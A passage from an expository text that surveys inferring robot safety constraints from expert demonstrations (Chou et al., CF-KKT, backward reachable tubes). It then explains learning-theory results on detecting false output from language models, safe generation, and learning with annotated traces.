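The learner could conclude less if the worker had gone up to row 3 immediately and walked its whole length, which also takes 8 moves. The learner would know only that at least one of the five cells between start and goal is forbidden. That excludes one of the 32 possible combinations, but the learner could not tell whether any particular cell is forbidden.

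Chou and colleagues turned this reasoning into a general method in 2018. It requires the cost that the expert minimizes and a model of how the robot moves. It has three steps:

1. For each demonstration, sample trajectories that cost less but still obey all the known limits, such as the robot's turning circle and the required start and goal. The sampler begins with one such trajectory, changes it by a random amount in a random direction without leaving the set of cheaper trajectories, and repeats this many times.
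2. Label every sampled trajectory unsafe.
3. Divide the space into cells and give each cell a variable that is 0 if the cell is safe and 1 if it is unsafe. The variables along each demonstration must add up to 0, and those along each unsafe trajectory must add up to at least 1. A solver for integer programs then looks for values that meet all these requirements.

Many solutions may exist. To test whether a cell must be unsafe, the program sets its variable to 0 and runs the solver again. If no solution remains, the cell must be unsafe. In the table, this test identifies only the cell in column 4.

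A trajectory that scores better than the demonstration on the expert's objective is not very informative if it differs in many places, since any of the new cells could be the unsafe one. Chou and colleagues therefore also sample changes to short stretches of a demonstration, because if a better-scoring trajectory changes only one point, that point must be unsafe.

One test used a 5-by-5 grid with a U-shaped obstacle and allowed diagonal moves. Four demonstrations alone left 256 possible unsafe sets. Adding the trajectories with lower objective values left only three. No further demonstration could have distinguished these three, because no route with a lower objective value passed through just one of the two uncertain cells.

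### What detours can and cannot reveal

Implied negative examples can make an unlearnable class learnable. For example, suppose the endless floor is a grid with at most one weak square. No learner can learn the class of such floors from a text. But if the log includes, for every square, an optimal trip from its left neighbour to its right neighbour, the trip takes 2 moves when the square is sound and 4 when it is weak. The log therefore labels every square and serves as an informant.

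Larger forbidden areas are harder to infer from demonstrations. Suppose the four squares around a fifth are all weak. No cart can reach the fifth square, so optimal trips are the same whether it is weak or sound. Chou and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. Their method can establish that a state is unsafe only if it lies in the outer layer of the unsafe set, which is no thicker than the distance the robot can cover in one time step. Any trajectory to a deeper state must first pass through this layer, which is enough to explain why the expert avoided that trajectory.

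The cost function also affects which constraints a learner can infer. If experts minimize distance, a straight trip yields no negative examples, because no shorter route exists. The learner therefore can't detect an obstacle that never forces an expert off a straight line.

### If the expert or the reward misleads the learner

The inference assumes the expert is competent. If the worker took 8 moves out of habit, the learner wrongly forbids a safe cell. This error makes the learner too cautious, and a later demonstration may reveal it. If someone else walks through the cell, its variable must be 0 for one trip and 1 for the other, so the integer program has no solution.

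A learner that misjudges the expert's costs can make a more dangerous error. Suppose it believes that the cell in column 4 is merely slow and takes 3 moves to enter. The direct route would then take 8 moves, the same as the detour, so the learner has no evidence that the cell is forbidden. A robot that allows anything not proved unsafe may later drive into the weak cell on a task where the detour is longer.

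Chou and colleagues can allow for imperfect experts if they know how far from optimal the experts may be. If a demonstration's cost c is at most 1 + δ times the lowest possible cost, then only trajectories that cost less than c/(1 + δ) are certainly unsafe. With a tolerance of 10%, the threshold for the 8-move route is about 7.3, so the 6-move route still counts as evidence. If experts may take a third more moves than necessary, the threshold is exactly 6 and the learner can conclude nothing.

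The experiment with people steering a car in a driving simulator used probabilities instead. Trajectories that cost less than 90% as much as the demonstration counted as certainly unsafe. Above 90%, the probability that a trajectory was unsafe fell steadily, reaching zero at the demonstration's own cost. As expected, the recovered map had the largest error of all the experiments.

### Optimality as an equation

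Sampling whole trajectories and dividing space into cells become impractical for a robot with many joints. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* introduces a more recent alternative, CF-KKT, for robots whose dynamics are unknown and whose constraint can have any shape.

The letters KKT stand for Karush, Kuhn and Tucker, who gave their names to the equations that a constrained optimum satisfies. Suppose someone chooses x to make a reward r(x) as large as possible, subject to c(x) ≤ 0. Under mild assumptions, there is a number λ ≥ 0 at the best choice such that

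r′(x) = λ c′(x) and λ c(x) = 0.

If the reward could still increase from x, the constraint must be preventing the increase, so λ is positive and c(x) = 0. If x lies well inside the permitted region, λ is 0 and the reward must already be at a peak.

For example, a driver's reward might rise by 1 for every km/h, with speed x constrained to stay at or below an unknown limit b, so that c(x) = x − b. The driver always goes at exactly 50 km/h. Both derivatives are 1, so λ is 1. Because λ is nonzero, c(50) = 0 and b = 50. The speeds alone imply only that b is at least 50, and the upper bound follows from the assumption that the driver is optimal.

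CF-KKT represents the constraint by a neural network and trains it to satisfy an approximate version of these equations along the demonstrations. It also generates negative examples, again without any unsafe action by the robot. A second network learns from the demonstrations how the robot moves. CF-KKT takes 24-step stretches of the demonstrations, adds random changes to the actions, and uses this second network to predict what would have happened. If the altered stretch is predicted to earn more reward than the expert's own actions, including an estimate of what the robot could still earn afterwards, CF-KKT treats that stretch, the "counterfactual" in the method's name, as forbidden.

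A lemma justifies this step for an ideal case in which the expert is optimal, the predictions are exact, and the program knows the best reward still achievable from each state without breaking the constraint. If an altered stretch earned more without breaking the constraint, the expert could have followed it and then continued in the best permitted way, for a higher total reward. This contradicts the expert's optimality, so any altered stretch that earns more must break the constraint somewhere. In practice none of the assumptions holds exactly, but on each of five tasks, at least 92% of the selected stretches violated the true constraint.

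The five tasks involve simulated walking and running robots. The main comparison is with ICSDICE, an earlier method that also works from recorded data but needs extra recordings that may include violations. The table gives the average number of steps, out of 1,000, at which the resulting robot broke the true constraint. In the last column, CF-KKT used a reward function learned by another network instead of the true one.

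| Robot and constraint | ICSDICE | CF-KKT | CF-KKT with learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, walking speed | 87.5 | 2.8 | 7.1 |
| Ant, joint speeds | 82.3 | 15.3 | 89.4 |
| Hopper, foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 | 65.1 |
| Half-cheetah, position | 83.0 | 54.3 | 133.5 |
| Walker, walking speed | 170.1 | 74.3 | 138.0 |

With the true reward, CF-KKT reduced violations on every task, by 35% to 97%, but none of the robots became fully safe. All the final policies still trained on the extra recordings, but CF-KKT learned the constraint without them. In four simple mazes, the overlap between the learned forbidden region and the true one, as a share of their combined area, averaged 0.71 for CF-KKT and 0.43 for ICSDICE.

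The last column shows how much the results depend on the reward. The network used there learned to predict the reward's value accurately, but the KKT equations use the reward's slope, which can be quite wrong even when the values are nearly right. On two tasks, the result was worse than ICSDICE. Also training the network to match the true slopes reduced violations on all five tasks, to 51.1 for the half-cheetah, for example, but this requires a designer who already knows those slopes, and therefore most of what matters about the reward.

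Imperfect experts also affected the results. In a simpler test, the researchers specified that the constraint was a lower limit on the robot's position, so the method had to estimate only the number. The true limit was −3. From one half-cheetah demonstration, the method recovered −2.98. For the ant it recovered −2.05, which the researchers link to demonstrations that satisfied the KKT equations less well. This error is on the safe side, since the learned rule forbids permitted positions between −3 and −2.05. ICSDICE's estimate for the ant was −3.99, which permits forbidden positions.

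Removing parts of CF-KKT shows what each kind of evidence contributes. For the ant's walking speed, the true constraint permits 77% of the extra recorded data. The constraint learned from the KKT equations alone permitted 99%, and the full method's permitted 68%. With the counterfactuals alone, the learned constraint permitted nothing, on this task or any other. The program checks the KKT equations only at the expert's own states, so they provide little information about the states the expert avoided. The counterfactuals supply implied negative examples, which need positive ones to show where the forbidden region ends.

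### Learning from safe experts with unknown aims

In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) build a convex safe set from demonstrations known to be safe. The experts may pursue different goals, and the learner doesn't need to know those goals or the dynamics.

The idea works for constraints on averages. Suppose a delivery vehicle's average noise per trip must not exceed a limit that the learner doesn't know. One driver averages 6 units and another 9, and both are within the limit. A robot that copies the first driver on half its trips and the second on the rest averages 7.5, which must also be within the limit, whatever the limit is. The same holds for any number of drivers, any mixture of their behaviour and any number of such limits, so the robot can choose the mixture that best suits its own task.

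This guarantee holds even if the experts are inefficient, as long as they are safe, but the learned set is then smaller than it could be. Lindner and colleagues show that the learned set converges to the true safe set if the experts are nearly optimal. The geometry suggests why. When the limits are linear, the permitted averages form a convex region with flat sides, and an expert who maximizes a linear reward ends up at one of its corners. The corners are also the tell-tale set for a convex polygon, so experts with sufficiently varied goals will supply it without being asked to demonstrate the limits.

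The guarantee applies only to averages, so it doesn't rule out a violation on a single trip if the constraint itself allows one. In a simulation, the learned constraints led to safe driving and carried over to new tasks. Methods that instead tried to infer the experts' rewards often learned unsafe behaviour.

SafeQIL, the method in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, trains a network to detect whether a state resembles those in the demonstrations, rather than inferring a constraint. If a state does not, SafeQIL penalizes it and caps the estimated value of any action there at the value of a demonstrated state. This makes the robot less likely to pursue high rewards in unfamiliar states.

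The researchers recorded 40 human demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks. SafeQIL's safety costs were 30% to 92% lower than those of a similar program that did not account for safety. They still averaged 29 to 70 per episode, whereas the human demonstrators' costs were zero. On the two tasks that involved pressing buttons and pushing objects, the robot's reward was slightly negative, so its safety may have come largely from achieving little.

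### States from which failure is unavoidable

A learner may infer a constraint other than the one the expert had in mind, even from perfect demonstrations. Suppose a heavy cart rolls along a corridor towards square 10, which is weak. In each time step, the cart can reduce its speed by at most 1, and it then moves as many squares as its new speed. From square 6 at speed 3, it can move to square 8, then square 9, and stop. From square 7 at speed 3, it moves to square 9 and then square 10, even if the driver brakes as hard as possible.

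Square 7 is sound, but a competent driver will never be there at speed 3. If each item is a combination of square and speed, this one never appears in the log, so the learner concludes that it is forbidden.

Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) show in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that this happens generally. The *failure set* contains the states in which failure has already occurred, such as a car touching a tree. The *backward reachable tube* contains those states and every state from which the driver cannot avoid failure if disturbances such as wind are as unfavourable as possible.

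The first result is that an expert who avoids the failure set behaves exactly like one who avoids the whole tube. An expert who enters the tube ends up in the failure set, so one who never fails never enters the tube. The tube contains the failure set, so an expert who avoids the tube also avoids failure. Therefore, no number of demonstrations can distinguish the two constraints.

The second result describes what a common method of inverse constrained reinforcement learning recovers. The method trains a policy to earn as much reward as the current constraint allows, then looks for a new constraint that penalizes states that this policy visits and the expert does not. Qadri and colleagues assume that both the policy and the expert act randomly enough to visit every state they are not forced to avoid. In the first round, the policy has no constraint, so it visits every state. The expert visits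 every state outside the tube and none inside it, so the states that only the policy visits are exactly the tube.

This assumption about the expert plays the same role as the completeness of a text and is just as demanding. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to guarantee in practice, though demonstrations of many different tasks cover more states than demonstrations of a single task.

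Qadri and colleagues tested the result with a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle. An agile version could change its speed and direction quickly, and a sluggish version had less than half as much control. For each version, they trained experts on about 200 start and goal pairs, inferred a constraint from the demonstrations, and separately computed the true tube on a grid of 8 million points. The inferred constraints resembled the tubes. For the sluggish car, the forbidden region was clearly larger than the obstacle. For the agile car, the tube and the obstacle nearly coincided, and they suggest this is why researchers working with agile systems have assumed they recover the obstacle itself. Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to parts of the space that the experts rarely visited.

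For a robot with the same dynamics as the expert, the tube is more useful than the failure set. A robot that checks only its next state against the failure set would accept square 7 at speed 3 and break through the floor two steps later. If it checks against the tube, it rejects that state while it can still avoid the failure.

The tube may be wrong for a different robot. A robot that can stop instantly has no reason to avoid square 7 at speed 3, but a constraint learned from the heavy cart forbids that state. The robot will be slower than necessary, and some tasks may become impossible.

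In the other direction, a constraint learned from the agile robot forbids only the weak square. Qadri and colleagues conclude that a sluggish robot can use this constraint without loss, because a policy that never reaches the weak square also stays out of the robot's own tube. This is true if the robot plans ahead and accounts for how slowly it brakes. If it only checks the next state against the constraint, it will brake too late.

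Their account of the tubes implies that a constraint inferred from a moderately agile robot would not restrict a sluggish one any further. The sluggish robot's tube contains the moderately agile robot's tube, so a sluggish robot that never fails already stays out of both. Yet they also expect the constraint to make the sluggish robot too cautious.

To recover the failure set itself, Qadri and colleagues propose collecting demonstrations from systems with different dynamics, learning a constraint from each, and forbidding only the states that all of these constraints forbid. Square 7 at speed 3 would then be permitted if at least one of the systems could stop in time. Every true tube contains the failure set, so if each constraint were learned perfectly, the combined constraint would never permit a failure. Imperfect learning makes the proposal riskier, because the combined constraint permits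 a dangerous state if even one learned constraint wrongly permits it.

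## Detecting false output from language models

A robot that learns a safety rule from positive examples may permit too much and never detect the error. A language model makes a similar error when it produces false statements, called hallucinations, along with true ones. Developers want a program that detects hallucinations.

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Montasser and colleagues, 2025) uses Angluin's theorem to determine when a program can detect false output from a language model. If the program learns only from true statements, detecting false ones is exactly as hard as learning the whole set of true statements.

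### The detection problem

The items are now statements, and the target K is the set of true ones. K belongs to a known countable hypothesis class. Let G be the set of statements the language model can produce. The detector receives a text for K, one true statement at a time, and may ask whether any statement is in G. After each example it answers either "no false output", which means G ⊆ K, or "false output". It succeeds if all its answers are right from some step on. A class allows detection if a single detector succeeds for every K in the class, every text for K and every set G.

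The detector therefore classifies the model as a whole, so a model with one false statement among infinitely many true ones gets the same result as a model that is always wrong.

Suppose the statements have the form "square n is sound", at most one square of the endless floor is weak, and the model outputs the statement for every square. The adversary that defeats every learner on this class also defeats every detector, even one with an exact description of the model's output. It only has to wait for the answer "false output" each time before it switches to a new weak square. If the detector at some stage never gives that answer, it is wrong, because one square is weak and the model's output includes the statement that it is sound. Otherwise every square eventually appears, so the model's output is all true, but the detector answers "false output" infinitely many times.

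### From a learner to a detector and back

**Theorem (Karbasi and colleagues).** A countable class allows detection from text if and only if it is learnable in the limit from text.

The tell-tale condition therefore decides which classes allow detection. The proof turns a learner into a detector and a detector into a learner.

Given a learner, we can build a detector by numbering all possible statements x₁, x₂, x₃, and so on. After n examples, the detector passes them to the learner and takes its current guess L. It answers "false output" if any of x₁ to xₙ is in G but not in L. Once the learner has settled, L equals K. If the model produces only true statements, the detector never answers "false output" from then on. If the model can produce a false statement xₘ, the detector finds it at every later step with n ≥ m.

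A learner built from a detector first takes the candidates among L₁ to Lₙ that contain all n examples. It runs a separate copy of the detector on each one, treating the candidate as if it were the output of a language model. It then returns the lowest-numbered candidate for which the detector answers "no false output".

This learner succeeds because the examples eventually rule out every wrong candidate before K on the list, except the proper supersets of K. Each of these supersets contains a false statement, so the detector eventually rejects them all for good, and it eventually approves K. Detecting false output is as hard as learning because a detector would rule out the supersets, which positive examples can't do.

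The learner applies the detector only to sets from the class, so knowing in advance that the model's output is a set in the class does not make detection easier.

### Correct output without a detector

Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved in *Language Generation in the Limit* that, for every countable class of infinite sets, a learner can eventually generate only valid new items, even when it cannot identify the set they belong to.

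Their generator looks for candidates that fit the data and lie inside every lower-numbered candidate that also fits. It picks the highest-numbered of these that it has considered so far and outputs an unseen member of that candidate. After some step, every candidate numbered lower than K that still fits the data contains K, so K qualifies. Any higher-numbered candidate that qualifies must lie inside K, so the output is valid.

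On the floor with at most one weak square, the generator names any unmentioned square except the lowest-numbered one. If a square is weak, it eventually becomes the lowest-numbered unmentioned square, and the generator avoids it from then on. If none is weak, every answer is right. The generator can stay within a part of K, whereas a detector has to judge any statement the model makes.

*GenLimitLib* (Li and Zhang, 2026) formalizes central parts of this theory, including Angluin's tell-tale condition and the generation theorem, in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. However, a generator that succeeds in the limit can still need infeasibly many examples, even for regular sets, as Arenas, Barceló and colleagues show in a later paper whose title also begins *Language Generation in the Limit*.

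### Detection with labelled errors

Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection is possible for every countable class if the detector receives an informant, which also includes false statements labelled as false. The detector simply answers "false output" if the model can produce a statement that has been labelled false so far, and "no false output" otherwise.

If the model produces only true statements, the answer "no false output" is right from the first step. If it can produce a false one, the informant eventually labels that statement false, and the detector's answer is right from then on. The detector changes its answer at most once. A report of false output is always correct, but "no false output" is provisional because a later label may overturn it.

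The rule doesn't use the hypothesis class, so it works for all sets of statements at once. It doesn't use the true statements either, so detection is always possible from negative examples alone. Identification from negative examples alone is not always possible. For example, it is impossible for the class of all finite sets. The equivalence between detection and identification depends on positive examples, because the learner built from a detector needs them to rule out candidates that are too small.

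In practice, the rule checks a model against a growing list of known errors. It can't detect a false statement that nobody has labelled, so it is much weaker than most people would expect a hallucination detector to be.

### From the theorem to real models

The impossibility result does not depend on an adversary choosing the order of the examples. Karbasi and colleagues say their results can be extended to examples drawn at random, using techniques from *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024).

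It does depend on G being infinite. A real model with a finite vocabulary and a maximum answer length can produce only finitely many statements, so a detector can succeed on every class from true statements alone. After n examples, it answers "no false output" only if every statement among x₁ to xₙ that the model can produce has appeared in the text. If G is finite and contains only true statements, they all appear eventually, whereas a false statement in G never does.

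This detector is useless because it flags every true statement until someone confirms it. The same method succeeds in the limit at detecting whether a single answer is false, by calling the answer false until it appears among the true statements. Success in the limit is therefore too weak a standard to show that a detector is useful. Most users also don't need a detector to be correct about an infinite set of outputs.

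Practical detectors usually judge one answer at a time and make some errors. In *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025) treat detection as a statistical test and compare it to recognizing inputs unlike a model's training data. In the benchmark *OpenHalDet* (2026), SelfCheck-NLI, a detector that checks whether a model's repeated answers agree, scored between 53 and 92 on 17 test sets, with a mean of 70. The theorem doesn't predict these scores or limit how far they could rise. Karbasi and colleagues suggest moving toward practical detection by asking only whether the share of false output exceeds some threshold.

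Such detectors can also use evidence that the theorem leaves out. In the theorem, G may be any set, even one unrelated to K. A real model has learned from text about the world, so its confidence, or the agreement among its answers, can be some evidence of what is true.

Other assumptions make the theoretical problem easier than the real one. The theory assumes that the set of true statements never changes, but "the shop is open" may be true today and false tomorrow. It assumes that the detector's examples contain no errors, unlike most text on the internet. It also assumes that the class contains the set of true statements. If the statements include all of arithmetic, no indexed family can contain that set, because no program can decide which arithmetical statements are true.

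The theorem rules out a detector that learns only from true statements and is guaranteed to reach the right verdict on any model, no matter which candidate in a rich class is the truth.

### Does the theorem support human feedback?

Karbasi and colleagues conclude that their results show the "fundamental importance of expert-labeled feedback" for detection. They also think the results help explain the success of reinforcement learning with human feedback, a training method in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give answers they rate highly.

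The proof gives this some support. To expose a faulty model, the detector needs only one labeled false statement that the model produces. People who judge the model's own answers are far more likely to supply one than people who label false statements chosen without regard to the model.

The most serious gap in the argument is that the theorem concerns a separate detector, while human feedback trains the model itself. The generation theorem shows that positive examples are enough in principle for a model that only has to produce valid new statements. The impossibility of detection therefore can't explain why a model would need negative feedback to become accurate.

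People also label only finitely many statements, whereas an informant eventually labels every one. If nobody ever checks a certain topic, the detector has at best positive examples there, and detection can again be impossible. Human raters may also compare two answers without deciding whether either is true, and they make mistakes. If an expert wrongly marks a true statement as false and the model can produce it, the simple rule will flag a faultless model forever. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how to handle noisy labels and how many labels are required.

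Labels can also fall short when the goal is to avoid harmful output. *Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos, 2026) studies a learner that sees the members of a set K, labelled 1, and the members of a harmful set H, labelled 0. The paper proves that such a learner cannot, in general, identify the safe set, which is K without its harmful members.

In their counterexample, K may be the set of all integers. H contains 0, all positive even numbers, and either all negative numbers or only those from −1 down to some limit. Whenever the learner guesses where the harmful negative numbers end, the adversary labels the next one harmful. If this continues forever, all negative numbers are harmful, and the learner never settles on that answer.

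The learner fails in this counterexample because it never gets confirmation that a number is safe, since the label 1 only means that the number is in K. Anastasopoulos and colleagues attribute the failure to missing negative examples, but every harmful number eventually receives its label. Feedback that marks bad answers without confirming good ones has the same defect if the aim is to identify the safe set. It is still enough to detect a model that produces harmful numbers, because the simple rule uses only the labels for harm.

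### Filters trained on acceptable output

Neither reduction depends on the statements being true, so the theorem also seems to apply to a safety filter trained only on acceptable output, though Karbasi and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. Let K be the set of acceptable outputs instead of true statements. Then a program that has seen only members of K can determine in the limit whether an arbitrary model ever produces unacceptable output if and only if the class of possible sets K is learnable from text.

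This limits what such a program can certify, but it doesn't rule out every use of a filter. A filter that passes only outputs found in its training data is safe, though it blocks many acceptable outputs. A more useful filter must generalize, and we cannot confirm from the examples alone that it passes only outputs in K.

Forbidding some outputs also makes generation harder. Anastasopoulos and colleagues define a safe generator as one that sees labelled members of K and of the forbidden set H, eventually produces only new, harmless members of K, and stops producing output if only finitely many harmless members exist. They prove that this task is at least as hard as ordinary identification, so the reassuring theorem about generation does not extend to safe generation.

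### Examples with a trace of the computation

There are other ways around the tell-tale condition besides labelled errors. Training data for language models often includes comments in code or step-by-step solutions, and three papers from 2026 examine what a learner can gain when positive examples come with this kind of extra information.

*Language Identification in the Limit with Computational Trace* (Peng, Saberi and Velegkas, 2026) adds to each example the steps a machine takes to accept it. For a finite automaton, these are the states it passes through, and for a Turing machine they include the contents of its memory. A learner given perfect traces can identify every set that some Turing machine recognizes, whereas no learner can identify even all regular sets from the examples alone.

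*Language Identification with Succinct Machine-Independent Traces* (Charikar, Kleinberg and Pabbaraju, 2026) uses much shorter annotations and needs no underlying machine. Each candidate has a rule that assigns one of a few colours to every string. An example's *trace* lists the colours of all its beginnings, from the empty string to the whole example. The learner knows every candidate's rule and sees each member of the target together with its trace.

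**Theorem.** With given colouring rules, an unrestricted learner can learn a countable class from these examples if and only if every set L in the class has a finite subset T such that, for every smaller candidate L′ that contains T, some member of L′ has a different trace under L′ than under L.

Without colours, no traces differ, so the condition is the same as Angluin's, which is that no candidate smaller than L may contain T. Colours allow a smaller candidate to contain T as long as its traces eventually differ from L's. The learner works like the tell-tale learner, but it also drops any candidate whose colours disagree with a trace it has seen. If the condition fails for L, an adversary can switch forever between L and smaller candidates with matching traces.

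The choice of colours matters. Suppose a robot can lift or wait, and either its rule is "never start the day with i lifts in a row", for some i, or it has no rule. These possibilities form an endless chain, so "no rule" has no tell-tale. Colours that only show whether each beginning is permitted don't help, because every beginning of a permitted sequence is itself permitted.

Charikar and colleagues instead count, at each point in a sequence, the next actions that can still lead to a permitted sequence, and add 1 if the sequence so far is itself permitted. If the rule forbids starting with three lifts, the trace of "lift, lift, wait" is 3, 3, 2, 3. The 2 appears after the second lift, when only waiting is allowed. With no rule, every number would be 3, so this one example shows that there is a rule.

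The same colours work for every countable class of non-empty sets. Let L be a proper subset of L′, and let z be a string in L′ but not in L. Enlarging a set never lowers a count, so we only need to find one place where the count is smaller under L than under L′.

- If z can still be extended to a member of L, its colour is smaller under L, because z is a member of L′ but not of L.
- Otherwise, take the longest beginning of z that can be extended to a member of L. The next letter of z is still possible under L′ but not under L, so the colour there is smaller under L.

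Either way, some member of L passes through that place, and its trace rules out L′ when it appears. For an alphabet of k letters, k + 1 colours are enough. Bhattamishra and colleagues used labels that listed every possible next symbol, but giving only the number of such symbols is sufficient.

To tolerate up to ℓ wrong colours in each trace, the learner needs traces that differ in more than 2ℓ places. Charikar and colleagues achieve this by using more colours, provided that each set has a member at least 2ℓ letters long. For two letters and one error per trace, their construction uses 64 colours instead of three.

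*Globally Consistent Coloring Schemes for Language Identification* (Charikar, Kleinberg and Pabbaraju, 2026) proves that one bit per example, given as a colour, is enough to learn every countable class of infinite sets. For each pair of candidates in which L is a proper subset of L′, the scheme picks an unused member of L and colours it red in L and blue in L′. All other items are blue. When the target is L, its red item eventually appears and rules out L′.

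On the floor with at most one weak square, staff could mark the log entry for square i + 1 in red if square i is weak, and use no red otherwise. The learner guesses "every square is sound" until it sees a red entry, which identifies the weak square. This works because the staff already know the answer and have agreed on a code, much like the teacher who hid a program in the choice of a negative example. The example shows how little extra information a learner needs, but not that ordinary comments or explanations contain that information.

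The code above also depends on the whole class. Charikar and colleagues prove that two colours are enough to fix the colours of every infinite set in advance so that they work in any countable class. But no such scheme with finitely many colours can be a Borel map, and practically every explicitly described rule is one, so nobody can write down a usable rule for the two-colour scheme. The counting rule is explicit and doesn't depend on the class, but it requires a colour for each step of every example.

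These results should also apply to false output. A detector can still be built from a learner that receives traces, so true statements with suitable traces would make detection possible for every countable class, without any labelled false statements. The traces would have to rule out wrong alternatives, as the colour 2 does by showing that the robot may not lift again. A model's written reasoning does not necessarily do this, because an argument can support a true statement without showing which other statements are false.
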